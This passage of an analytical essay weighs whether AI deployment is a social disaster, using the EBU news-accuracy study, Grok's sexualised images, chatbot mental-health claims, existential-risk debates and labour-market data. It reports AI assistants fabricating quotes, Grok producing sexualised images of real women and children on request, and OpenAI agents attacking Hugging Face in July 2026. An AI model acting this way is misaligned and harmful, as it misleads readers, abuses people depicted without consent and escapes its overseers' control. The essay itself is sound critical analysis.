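The argument for a disaster is stronger at the level of society. One role of a society is to protect its members from unlawful demands by the state, and in both countries that protection failed for years. The Royal Commission found that none of the bodies that should have stopped Robodebt, including the Ombudsman and the appeals tribunal, had really hindered it. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court sided with the authority until 2019. Everyone depends on these institutions, so their failure concerned more people than those who received bills.

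However, the institutions failed in one area of the law and kept working in others. The tribunal helped the Australians who reached it, and the courts eventually stopped both schemes. An error that lasts for years in one kind of case is a grave injustice, but it does not seriously disrupt a whole society. The argument would be much stronger if the same failure had occurred at once in benefits, taxes, policing and immigration, and no court could correct it.

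## Chatbots and image generators released to the public

Chatbots and image generators come closer to what critics mean by unrestricted deployment than Robodebt does, which was one government's scheme and followed a simple rule. They learn from huge amounts of data, and companies have released them to anyone with an internet connection. In an October 2025 essay for the newsletter Disconnect, the technology critic Paris Marx called generative AI (AI that produces text, images or video) a societal disaster.

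### Marx's charges

Marx thinks generative AI is polluting the supply of information, so that many people can no longer tell real material from fake. The essay's main example is a fake news report, styled as one from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, in which the leading candidate for president of Ireland withdrew days before the vote. Many thousands of people saw it before social media companies took copies down. Marx also blames generative AI for sexual fakes of real people, mostly women and girls, for breakdowns and suicides among people who came to depend on chatbots, and for the water and electricity that data centres consume. Marx thinks companies such as Google and Meta push the products on the public anyway because people then spend longer on their platforms and see more advertisements.

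Much of the essay is a warning about the future. Marx wants governments to act "before it's too late", because generative AI may be impossible to roll back once it has spread as far as social media. This is the Collingridge dilemma again, and it implies that the worst damage is still to come, so this part of the argument describes a hazard.

Marx also accuses the industry of talking about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, to distract governments from existing harms. The accusation matters more if those harms are severe. There is fairly good evidence on harms involving news and sexual images, and much less on harms to mental health.

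### News answers and the 45 percent figure

Marx writes that generative AI misrepresents the story 45 percent of the time when people ask it for news. The number comes from a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) reports that 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The organisers took the questions from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and did not try to trick the assistants. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

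In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers from May and June 2025 without knowing which assistant had produced them. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it falsely attributed opinions to the broadcaster. A problem was "significant" if it had a material effect, which for accuracy meant that it could materially mislead a reader.

In one answer to a Dutch broadcaster, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death. Perplexity made up two quotations about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors and altered a third.

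The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, followed by accuracy at 20 percent and context at 14 percent. A fully correct answer could still have a significant sourcing problem if it gave no link or linked to the wrong page. Gemini had these sourcing problems so often that 76 percent of its answers had a significant problem of some kind, compared with about 34 percent for the other three assistants together.

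The 45 percent is therefore not the share of answers that misrepresent the story. A better estimate would leave out sourcing problems. EBU does not give that total, but it reports the share of answers with other significant problems for the six worst and six best of the 30 questions. This share ranges from 38 to 48 percent for the six worst and from 9 to 18 percent for the six best. The other 18 questions must lie between 18 and 38 percent, so the average for all 30 is between about 23 and 35 percent. EBU applies the word "misrepresented" to a lower figure, 15 percent, which is the share of answers citing a broadcaster's content that got something significantly wrong.

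Others besides Marx overstated the result. Advanced Television's *Study* (2025), a trade report, also claims in its headline that AI misrepresents news content 45 percent of the time, and the EBU's own web page says AI "routinely misrepresents" it. Even so, an error rate of a quarter or a third would be intolerable in a newspaper.

The results depended heavily on the question. Not counting sourcing problems, 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants mixed up articles from different dates, so they did worst on stories where the facts kept changing, such as ongoing emergencies.

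The assistants had been improving. The share of answers in the BBC's sample with a significant problem fell from 51 percent in its first study, which used answers from December 2024, to 37 percent in the second, six months later. The comparison is rough because the first study used paid versions of some assistants and included more questions about fast-moving stories. Developers have also replaced the models since. OpenAI had already put GPT-5 into the free version of ChatGPT by the time the results came out, so the 45 percent figure describes products that many people had stopped using.

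The raters did not assess newspaper articles or ordinary search results in the same way, so we cannot tell from the study how much worse off a reader is with an assistant. They also worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for readers, although each broadcaster's project team checked every significant problem they reported. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test, which probably favoured the assistants.

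These errors do not amount to a disaster under the four tests. In a survey of 48 countries, about 7 percent of people used AI assistants for news in a given week, and most of them presumably had other sources too, so it is hard to find a community whose functioning the errors seriously disrupted. The errors come closer to meeting the capacity test, because checking a single answer could take a journalist several hours, which no ordinary reader will spend, and just over a third of British adults say they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. Each error has a clear cause, since the assistant made it, but the errors have no clear boundary because they are scattered through millions of separate conversations.

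A better case for a disaster would rest on how the errors affect trust over many years. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender compare synthetic text to a spill. They argue that the longer it continues, the harder it becomes to find trustworthy sources, or to trust them once found. This resembles the fear that Erikson describes after toxic disasters. A little evidence supports their argument. In a British survey that EBU cites, 42 percent of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. But they were predicting their own reactions, and no one has yet shown that AI summaries have reduced trust in news.

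### Grok and the sexualised images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on his social network, X. Anyone could reply to a photograph on X and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs. On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini.

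Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted the images for a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, using data from a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many.

They had AI models sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 percent of all the images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images. It classed 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualised, and scaled this up to about three million. It also classed 101 as sexualised images of likely children, and scaled this up to 23,338. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok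 flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports CCDH's results.

The sample contained only 101 such images, so through sampling error alone the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. People have nonetheless repeated the estimate with more certainty. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), for example, the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. CCDH's definition of a sexualised image was much broader and included people in underwear or swimwear.

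The definition did not mention consent either, so Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would presumably have counted. Other groups counted different things. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in "minimal attire" in 53 percent of more than 20,000 Grok images, mostly from before the surge. The detection company Copyleaks looked for sexualised images that were clearly non-consensual, and Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports the company's conservative estimate of roughly one a minute on 31 December. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* calculates that CCDH's total amounts to 190 a minute. The figures differ partly because the groups covered different dates and could see different amounts of X, but researchers also have no agreed vocabulary. *Deepfake Pornography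 is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) lists half a dozen competing terms, some of which cover all intimate images and others only explicit ones.

Grok almost certainly made millions of sexualised images in under two weeks. The number that were illegal, or showed someone who had not consented, is much less certain. The number of victims is also unknown, because one woman could appear in hundreds of images. For example, Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for fake sexual videos, had 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

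### What the restrictions changed

On 8 January 2026, X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later, it said nobody could use Grok's account there to put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. According to Engadget, 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January.

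The company added limits within about two weeks, and the surge of harmful public output subsided. This is the closest there has been to a before-and-after test of unrestricted release, and it supports the critics' claim that the lack of limits caused the harm.

The experiment is flawed. Interest in a craze fades on its own, and charging for images discourages harmless requests as well as abusive ones. Nobody published a count for the weeks after the restrictions to compare with the 4.4 million, and some users may have moved to the app. Weak safeguards alone also don't explain the start of the surge, because Grok had the same safeguards a few days earlier, when it was posting far fewer images. Then Musk, the network's owner, advertised the feature, which brought many more people to a tool that was already hazardous because of its weak safeguards.

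Regulators reacted quickly at first, and governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that one question was whether X had assessed the risks before making a significant change to its service, as the Online Safety Act requires. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue.

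The later stages have been slow. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) listed the case as still open on 14 October, nine months after it began. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that day that Grok still produced sexualised images when prompted. The European Commission had not ruled on its own investigation by early December. Vergnolle notes that X left Grok out of three risk assessment reports that EU law required. Britain and the EU both had rules that should have made X look for the danger before releasing Grok, and the release was unrestricted mainly because nobody enforced them in time.

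The EU has since added a more specific rule to its AI Act, which from 2 December 2026 bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services.

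William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a system is not banned merely because it can make such images. The ban covers systems built to make them. It also covers a general system that lacks adequate safeguards, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of using the system without significant technical modification. This second category is close to a legal definition of unrestricted release, and the ban puts the duty on the provider rather than relying on each victim to complain.

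However, the ban on images of adults covers only intimate parts and sexually explicit acts. It probably does not cover an image in which Grok put a woman in a bikini, although bikinis and underwear seem to account for much of the three million images in the scandal that made the ban urgent. The Commission's guidelines, which were still in draft in December, may settle some doubtful cases.

The Grok case largely meets two of the four tests, cause and boundary. The cause is not completely simple. Marsh points out in *Sexualized images on X* that Grok is far from the only source of AI-generated sexual images on X, and other tools for digitally undressing people already existed. But those tools had never been built into a large social network, where anyone could use them in public on a stranger's photograph. The boundary is clear for the public part of the episode, which ran from late December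 to mid-January.

The case is weaker on disruption. X itself kept functioning, and on 6 January its head of product announced the highest engagement in the network's history. The community that suffered would have to be women and girls who post pictures of themselves on X. Unlike the victims of Robodebt, they were a recognisable group beforehand. If many of them stopped posting or left, that would be a serious disruption of the group's life, but no one has measured whether they did. As for capacity, a woman whose picture Grok had altered could do little except ask for the result to be deleted, but X was able to stop most of the public abuse with its own resources once it decided to. The episode was an AI incident under the OECD's definition, and almost certainly a serious one, but on present evidence it was not a disaster.

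### Mental health and the missing comparison group

Marx relies on news stories for the claim about mental health, some of which describe young people who killed themselves after a chatbot had coached them. The products also have features that might make dependence more likely. Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that reviews media and technology for families, objects that Grok's "relationship levels" and "streaks" of use that unlock special clothing encourage unhealthy attachment. Such features are evidence of a hazard, but they do not show how many people have been harmed.

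Counting users in distress may seem to answer that question. In one week, a company with 800 million weekly users might find signs of suicidal planning in the conversations of 1.2 million users (0.15 percent) and signs of psychosis or mania in those of 560,000 (0.07 percent). Either number is larger than the number of people who received a Robodebt.

But in any group of 800 million people, a great many are suicidal in a given week, whatever software they use. Some turn to a chatbot because they are already desperate. Talking to it may make some people worse and help others feel better, and the 1.2 million would include all of them.

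To separate these possibilities, researchers need a comparison group of similar people who don't use the chatbot. Suppose 0.12 percent of the comparison group show the same signs of suicidal planning. The difference of 0.03 percentage points would then suggest that the chatbot was leading 240,000 people a week to plan suicide. If the figure in the comparison group were 0.18 percent, the same 1.2 million would suggest that the chatbot was preventing 240,000 people a week from doing so.

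Small errors can also greatly distort counts of rare conditions. If the software that scans the conversations wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, it would produce 400,000 false alarms, enough to account for most of the 560,000 apparent cases of psychosis or mania. The software would also miss anyone who never mentioned their state of mind to the chatbot.

A good comparison group is hard to find. People who avoid chatbots probably differ from users in age, loneliness and much else, and they become rarer every year. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to a chatbot or a waiting list, but suicide is so uncommon that a trial would need an enormous number of participants to detect an effect on it. Trials can more easily measure loneliness or symptoms of depression.

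The companies themselves are in a better position to test whether fewer limits do harm, which is the claim at issue. They could give a random half of their users a version with stricter limits, such as one that ends long conversations with people in crisis and refers them to a helpline, and see which half does better. This would not show whether the world is better off with chatbots.

Lawsuits provide a different kind of evidence. A court can read one person's conversations and the company's internal messages, then decide whether the company ignored a danger it should have foreseen. Asbestos trials revealed a good deal this way. But lawsuits can't show how often chatbots cause harm, because people whom a chatbot helped through a bad night have no reason to sue. Estimating the danger from lawsuits alone would be the opposite of the mistake asbestos workers made when they judged it by the colleagues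 who had stayed healthy.

Claims of benefit call for the same caution, because neither a satisfied user nor a tragic story proves a general effect. Hanna and Bender complain that companies offer text generators as a remedy for poor people's lack of access to health care. A chatbot might well be worse than a therapist but better than nothing, so its effect depends on what the person would otherwise have had.

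On the four tests, the mental-health claim depends on cause, and the evidence for it is so far the weakest of the three. A suicide is far more than most families can cope with, and the OECD's draft classes a death that a chatbot led to, even indirectly, as a serious incident. To call many such deaths a disaster, one would have to know that chatbots had increased their number. The additional deaths, if there were any, would be as easy to overlook as the early asbestos deaths. Researchers could draw the boundary only afterwards, from statistics, and only if someone had kept records of who used which chatbot.

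### Present harms and existential risk

In 2023 hundreds of industry leaders signed a statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Hanna and Bender regard such statements as hype that steers regulators towards imaginary dangers and away from wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. Marx makes the same complaint about an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Marx particularly criticises one signatory, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, for treating problems such as fake videos as a distraction from the real threat.

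Part of this argument is that AI companies have selfish reasons to warn of catastrophe. Warning that AI might end the world makes it seem powerful enough to be worth investing in, and a company that worries publicly about the distant future can look responsible while it releases whatever it likes today. This may be true of some executives, but it doesn't explain the 2025 statement well, since the statement asks governments to forbid what the leading companies are trying to build. A company's warning can also be true even if its reasons for giving it are selfish.

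The argument also assumes that attention is scarce, so that time spent on extinction is taken from people who are suffering now. The Grok case does not fit this very well. Ofcom opened its investigation a week after first contacting X, and less than a year later the EU had a new ban in force, all while the debate about superintelligence continued. Reaching a decision under existing law was slow, but slow procedure is enough to explain that. However, one scandal can't show what governments would have done if nobody had ever mentioned extinction, and it is easier to get politicians to care about sexual images of children than about almost any other harm. The users of a misleading news assistant have not received the same attention.

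Finally, Marx, Hanna and Bender think the feared scenarios are fantasy. Hanna and Bender wrote in early 2024 that language models cannot reason, and Marx wrote in 2025 that the superintelligence scenario is "not at all realistic". Both judgements now look weak enough to need a new defence. Since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it has been harder to dismiss every worry about out-of-control AI systems as fiction, even though an attack on one company is far less severe than extinction.

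Distinguishing hazards from disasters resolves some of the disagreement between people who focus on extinction from AI and people who focus on its present harms. Extinction is at most a serious hazard, because it has not happened, while the Grok images have already caused harm. Taking one concern seriously is no reason to doubt the other, and the two camps often want similar rules. For example, X may have neglected a duty to assess the risks of a significant change before making it, and that duty would be just as useful for a system that its developers feared they could not control.

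## AI at work and the case for treating it as an ordinary technology

If AI deployment were a disaster for society, its effects should show up at work, because nearly every household depends on wages and employers across an economy can buy the same AI system in the same month. But work is also where people who reject the word "disaster" have their best evidence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue at length against treating AI as exceptional. They compare it with electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

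They want people to treat AI as a tool whose effects depend on the people and organisations that use it, rather than as a separate species that might slip out of control. They don't mean that AI is harmless or dull. In a guide published that September in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they write that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

### Why a leap in AI may not cause a leap in the economy

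Narayanan and Kapoor separate several stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into a product. A person or firm then adopts the product. Diffusion is the wider spread of adoption, and it may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in the methods does not cause an equally sudden change in the economy.

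Electricity is the main example in the case for treating AI as an ordinary technology. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrifying existing factories. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

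People who have access to a product may also use it very little. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. ChatGPT's "thinking" models work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI added them, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on a given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide. The guide adds that use then rose dramatically because GPT-5 selected the thinking model automatically. That weakens their argument a little, because a developer can sometimes remove a barrier to use very quickly.

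Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. They cite a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which happens only after someone suspects the disease. The example shows why hospitals should be cautious about such tools, but it is weak evidence that they are, because these hospitals had already installed this one.

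Robodebt is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor because the Australian government expanded it so quickly. They could reply that it used simple arithmetic, and they do observe that most software that makes predictions about individuals relies on decades-old statistical methods. That supports their claim that new methods spread slowly, but the slow spread of advanced AI does not protect people from the hasty use of cruder technology.

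Narayanan and Kapoor also explain that regulation often enforces the limits on how quickly AI is adopted, as when the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices. Their argument relies partly on the limits that critics want more of, so it does not defend unrestricted deployment. They favour regulating AI sector by sector, according to how people use it. They think self-driving cars went fairly well because a crash is easy to attribute to a product and regulators could revoke a company's licence, while social media went worse because its harms are difficult to attribute and regulators were slow. They accept that some uses of AI will resemble social media. Grok's sexualised images of strangers were a clear case, and users could make them without the kind of reorganisation that slows adoption in factories.

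### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience for the most serious dangers, meaning the capacity of a system to absorb harm and keep its essential functions. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who has powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models (those anyone can download and run).

"AI as Normal Technology" questions whether nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI models, can work, because the knowledge needed to build them is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling. It also argues that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If thousands of products depend on a few approved models, a flaw in one model affects every product built on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. Models also can't reliably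 refuse harmful requests, because the same request for a persuasive email could be for marketing or fraud. Email filters and well-trained employees are better placed to stop the fraud.

"AI as Normal Technology" proposes resilience measures that include early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, AI tools for people who defend computer systems, and protection for whistleblowers, a free press and fair labour markets. In disaster research terms, these policies reduce vulnerability and raise capacity.

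The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted half of this case in a May essay, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He agreed that AI was changing the labour market slowly. Economic growth was average, American unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But he thought AI's dangers were not normal, because new models acquire abilities their developers do not expect, including some that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. He therefore took seriously the idea that governments should stop companies from selling some products.

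Narayanan and Kapoor replied the same month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They concede that slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse instead depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. Automated tools have long been better than people at finding certain flaws in software. Anyone could download these tools, but they came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do.

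They admit that the internet's early years were still rough, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. They also admit that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, which the US federal government does badly. It had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing rules, which both sides of the debate support. This is a serious weakness in their position. Restriction may work poorly, but the resilience they recommend barely exists yet, and it protects only societies that have invested in it.

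In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) maintained that the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. He said he was not worried about that possibility. A footnote in the 2025 guide had more openly conceded that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if recursive self-improvement happens. Neither Narayanan nor Kapoor seems to have responded to the other awkward event of July 2026, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. At least, none of the titles on their own list of main essays, which runs to August 2026, is about it.

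Other critics attack the word "normal". The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but thinks the more important question is whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. oliviahelens also objects that gradual effects do not make a technology continuous with past ones. This seems logically right, since something unprecedented could still arrive slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They claim only that benefits and harms occur when people deploy AI, which leaves many opportunities to influence the result. They call this claim "almost tautological", so it is hard to refute but rules out very little.

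Treating AI as a normal technology does not rule out a disaster. Asbestos was a very ordinary technology, and it spread gradually through established industries while inspectors had many opportunities to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions and exploitation. They list "massive job losses in specific occupations" among the harms that AI may cause, along with greater inequality and more surveillance, and argue that such harms matter more than catastrophic ones if AI is normal. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars discuss one another's work, their argument does not extend to laws against present harms, including the displacement of workers. Showing that AI has not been a disaster at work therefore requires data about jobs.

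### The missing young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study, provides some of the most detailed American data. It uses payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for companies with more than 26 million workers. The study follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help to automate. Software development and customer service are among the fields with many such tasks.

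They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, it grew by about 4 percent.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Between 2022 and 2026, their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. This shortfall was 15 percent in data to July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in exposed jobs rose by about 10 percent.

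Young workers who already had jobs mostly kept them. Their departure rate fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in other jobs, so the gap comes from firms hiring fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, though, cite suggestive evidence from California that layoffs rose among exposed graduates. Base pay has not adjusted much.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in different occupations. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to Claude. It did not fall in the same way where users mostly work through tasks with Claude's help, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly in those occupations. The researchers consider this their best evidence of how AI affects employment. AI may be replacing knowledge that can be written down and taught, which is most of what new graduates have to offer,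 while making practical experience more valuable.

They stress that they have not shown AI caused the gap. Remote work is a rival explanation, because many exposed jobs can be done from home, and firms may find it harder to train beginners when staff work from home. High interest rates could also have hurt some occupations more than others. To test these explanations, they compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, this time in firms with records going back to 2018, and adjusted for each explanation in turn.

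| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 (percentage points) | Approximate 95 percent margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | ±8 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | 17 | ±8 |
| Amount of remote work in the occupation | 15 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a college education | 9 | ±10 |
| Interest rates, amount of remote work and education together | 8 | ±11 |

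Remote work therefore explains only a small part of the gap. Education may explain about half, and the gap that remains after adjusting for it could be due to chance. This is hard to interpret. Something other than AI may have damaged the market for graduates, or AI may do its damage mainly in graduate jobs, in which case adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which counts somewhat against the first possibility.

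Other weaknesses in the study are harder to answer. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already moving apart at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, although by November 2022 the gap between them was about what it had been before. The sample overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs, and national surveys show a smaller gap. According to an overview of AI and jobs by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young exposed workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. This supports the finding, but ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November, so if hiring slowed earlier that year, something else must have started the decline.

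AI probably accounts for some of the missing jobs, but nobody can yet say how many, so cause is uncertain under the four tests. The boundary is fairly clear because payroll records show dates and occupations.

Disruption is difficult to judge because payroll records can show that a firm hired fewer programmers, but not what happened to the people it would otherwise have hired. Some presumably took jobs less exposed to AI, which were growing. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds at these firms fell by only about 2 percent, although employment grew in every older group, including by 11 percent in one. The decline is a real setback for people starting their careers, but it is nowhere near a breakdown in the life of a generation.

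Young people's exposure to AI does not determine how well they can cope with it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes work by Manning and Aguirre on which groups and places are most exposed to AI and which could best adapt to job losses. A well-qualified 23-year-old with supportive parents might spend an unpleasant year looking for work and then be fine. The danger could grow if firms stop training beginners and later run short of experienced staff. That is a hazard at present, and it resembles Doctorow's worry that offices will lose the ability to do their own work.

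The hiring gap also has little to do with a lack of limits on AI. If an AI company tested its model more thoroughly before release, employers could trust it with more of the work that beginners used to do, and the gap might widen. To narrow the gap, limits would have to apply to employers rather than models, for example by requiring them to train new staff. If AI is causing the gap, it is harming beginners, but this is only weak evidence against unrestricted deployment.

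### More code, but not much more software

Evidence on the benefits is also mixed. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study had records of when each developer used AI tools, and compared those who began using one with similar developers who had not. It measured coding activity in commits, the batches of changes that a programmer saves to a project.

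Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised programmers' activity by 40 percent. Adding agents that write code in conversation with the programmer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work by themselves brought it to 180 percent. But these programmers started only 50 percent more projects and made only 30 percent more releases, MIT Sloan reports. In four app stores, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total app use.

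Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. If people still have to decide what software to build and check that it works, faster coding makes the queue for those steps longer. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are like left and right shoes, so more of one is useless without more of the other. Higher values mean easier replacement.

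The standard formula that economists use for such cases shows how severe a bottleneck 0.25 implies. Suppose that output depends equally on an AI part A and a human part H, each starting at 1 (the equal weights are an assumption, to keep the sum simple). The formula is then

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where the exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If A rises by 180 percent to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by about 24 percent. If A became infinite, output would still rise by only 26 percent. Almost all of the possible gain has already happened, and getting more requires speeding up the human part.

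This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that better AI does not translate directly into economic change. They argue that studies of professionals using AI usually find modest benefits, which come more from helping workers than from replacing them. But the GitHub study measures how much software people produce and use, not its quality. A tool that saves programmers time also has some value, even if they don't produce more software.

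The bottleneck also suggests why experienced workers and beginners might fare so differently. Narayanan predicted in an interview with Yascha Mounk for Persuasion that AI will do any task someone can specify precisely, leaving people the vaguer work of deciding what to do next (quoted in Kling, 2026, *AI Links, 7/18/2026*). Experienced staff already do much of that vaguer work. Beginners usually start on tasks someone else has specified, so even this fairly hopeful view includes a problem for people looking for their first job.

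### Good on average, bad for some

Suppose a new technology makes 95 people better off by $1,000 each and costs another five people $15,000 each. The gains come to $95,000 and the losses to $75,000, so the hundred people are on average $200 better off. The five who lost may still be ruined. The winners could repay them in full and have $20,000 left over, but the five will stay worse off unless a government or an employer arranges the repayment.

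AI can benefit people on average and still severely harm a minority. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. They want governments to strengthen social safety nets and compensate people who lose from automation. They also suggest taxing AI companies to support the arts and journalism, which they think AI has harmed.

A loss can go uncompensated without being a disaster. If five people in different cities and trades each suffered such a loss, these would be personal misfortunes, however serious. If all five were the translators for one small town's court, and the court could no longer hold trials for people who needed an interpreter, their losses would begin to disrupt a community. Narayanan and Kapoor name translators and copywriters as occupations that have already lost a substantial number of jobs. An occupation can be a community in the OECD's sense, so a study of what happened to translators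 and their families might provide better evidence for calling AI a disaster than any national average could.

### Earlier panics about technology

Another argument against the word "disaster" is that people have panicked about new technologies before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any description of bomb-making online. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, sought a way for officials to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. Online banking and shopping now depend on encryption. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from such cases that governments should not use extraordinary powers by default.

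Their guide gives a more recent example. According to the guide, many people expected AI to be manipulating elections by now, but this had not happened as of September 2025. Weeks later, thousands of people saw the fake RTÉ report about the Irish presidential election. One fake broadcast does not show that anyone changed an election, but it makes the prediction look less foolish. The guide also acknowledges that "AI psychosis" and other effects of chatbots on their users surprised most observers. If people worried about the wrong things, that is a reason to distrust specific predictions, but not to expect little harm.

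The best reply to the argument is that some warnings, such as those about asbestos, were right, though Hansen and Tickner's review of false alarms could not establish how often warnings in general are mistaken. Terrorists' use of dynamite also helped bring about a lasting expansion of police surveillance, which Narayanan and Kapoor mention as a case in which society accepted greater government powers. History therefore contains precedents for both sides, and choosing between them requires knowing whether AI is more like encryption or asbestos, which is the point in dispute.

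Even the bomb-making bill is an imperfect example of panic. Congress eventually passed a narrower version, which covered people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime by giving them instructions. That seems reasonable, and without the alarm there might have been no law.

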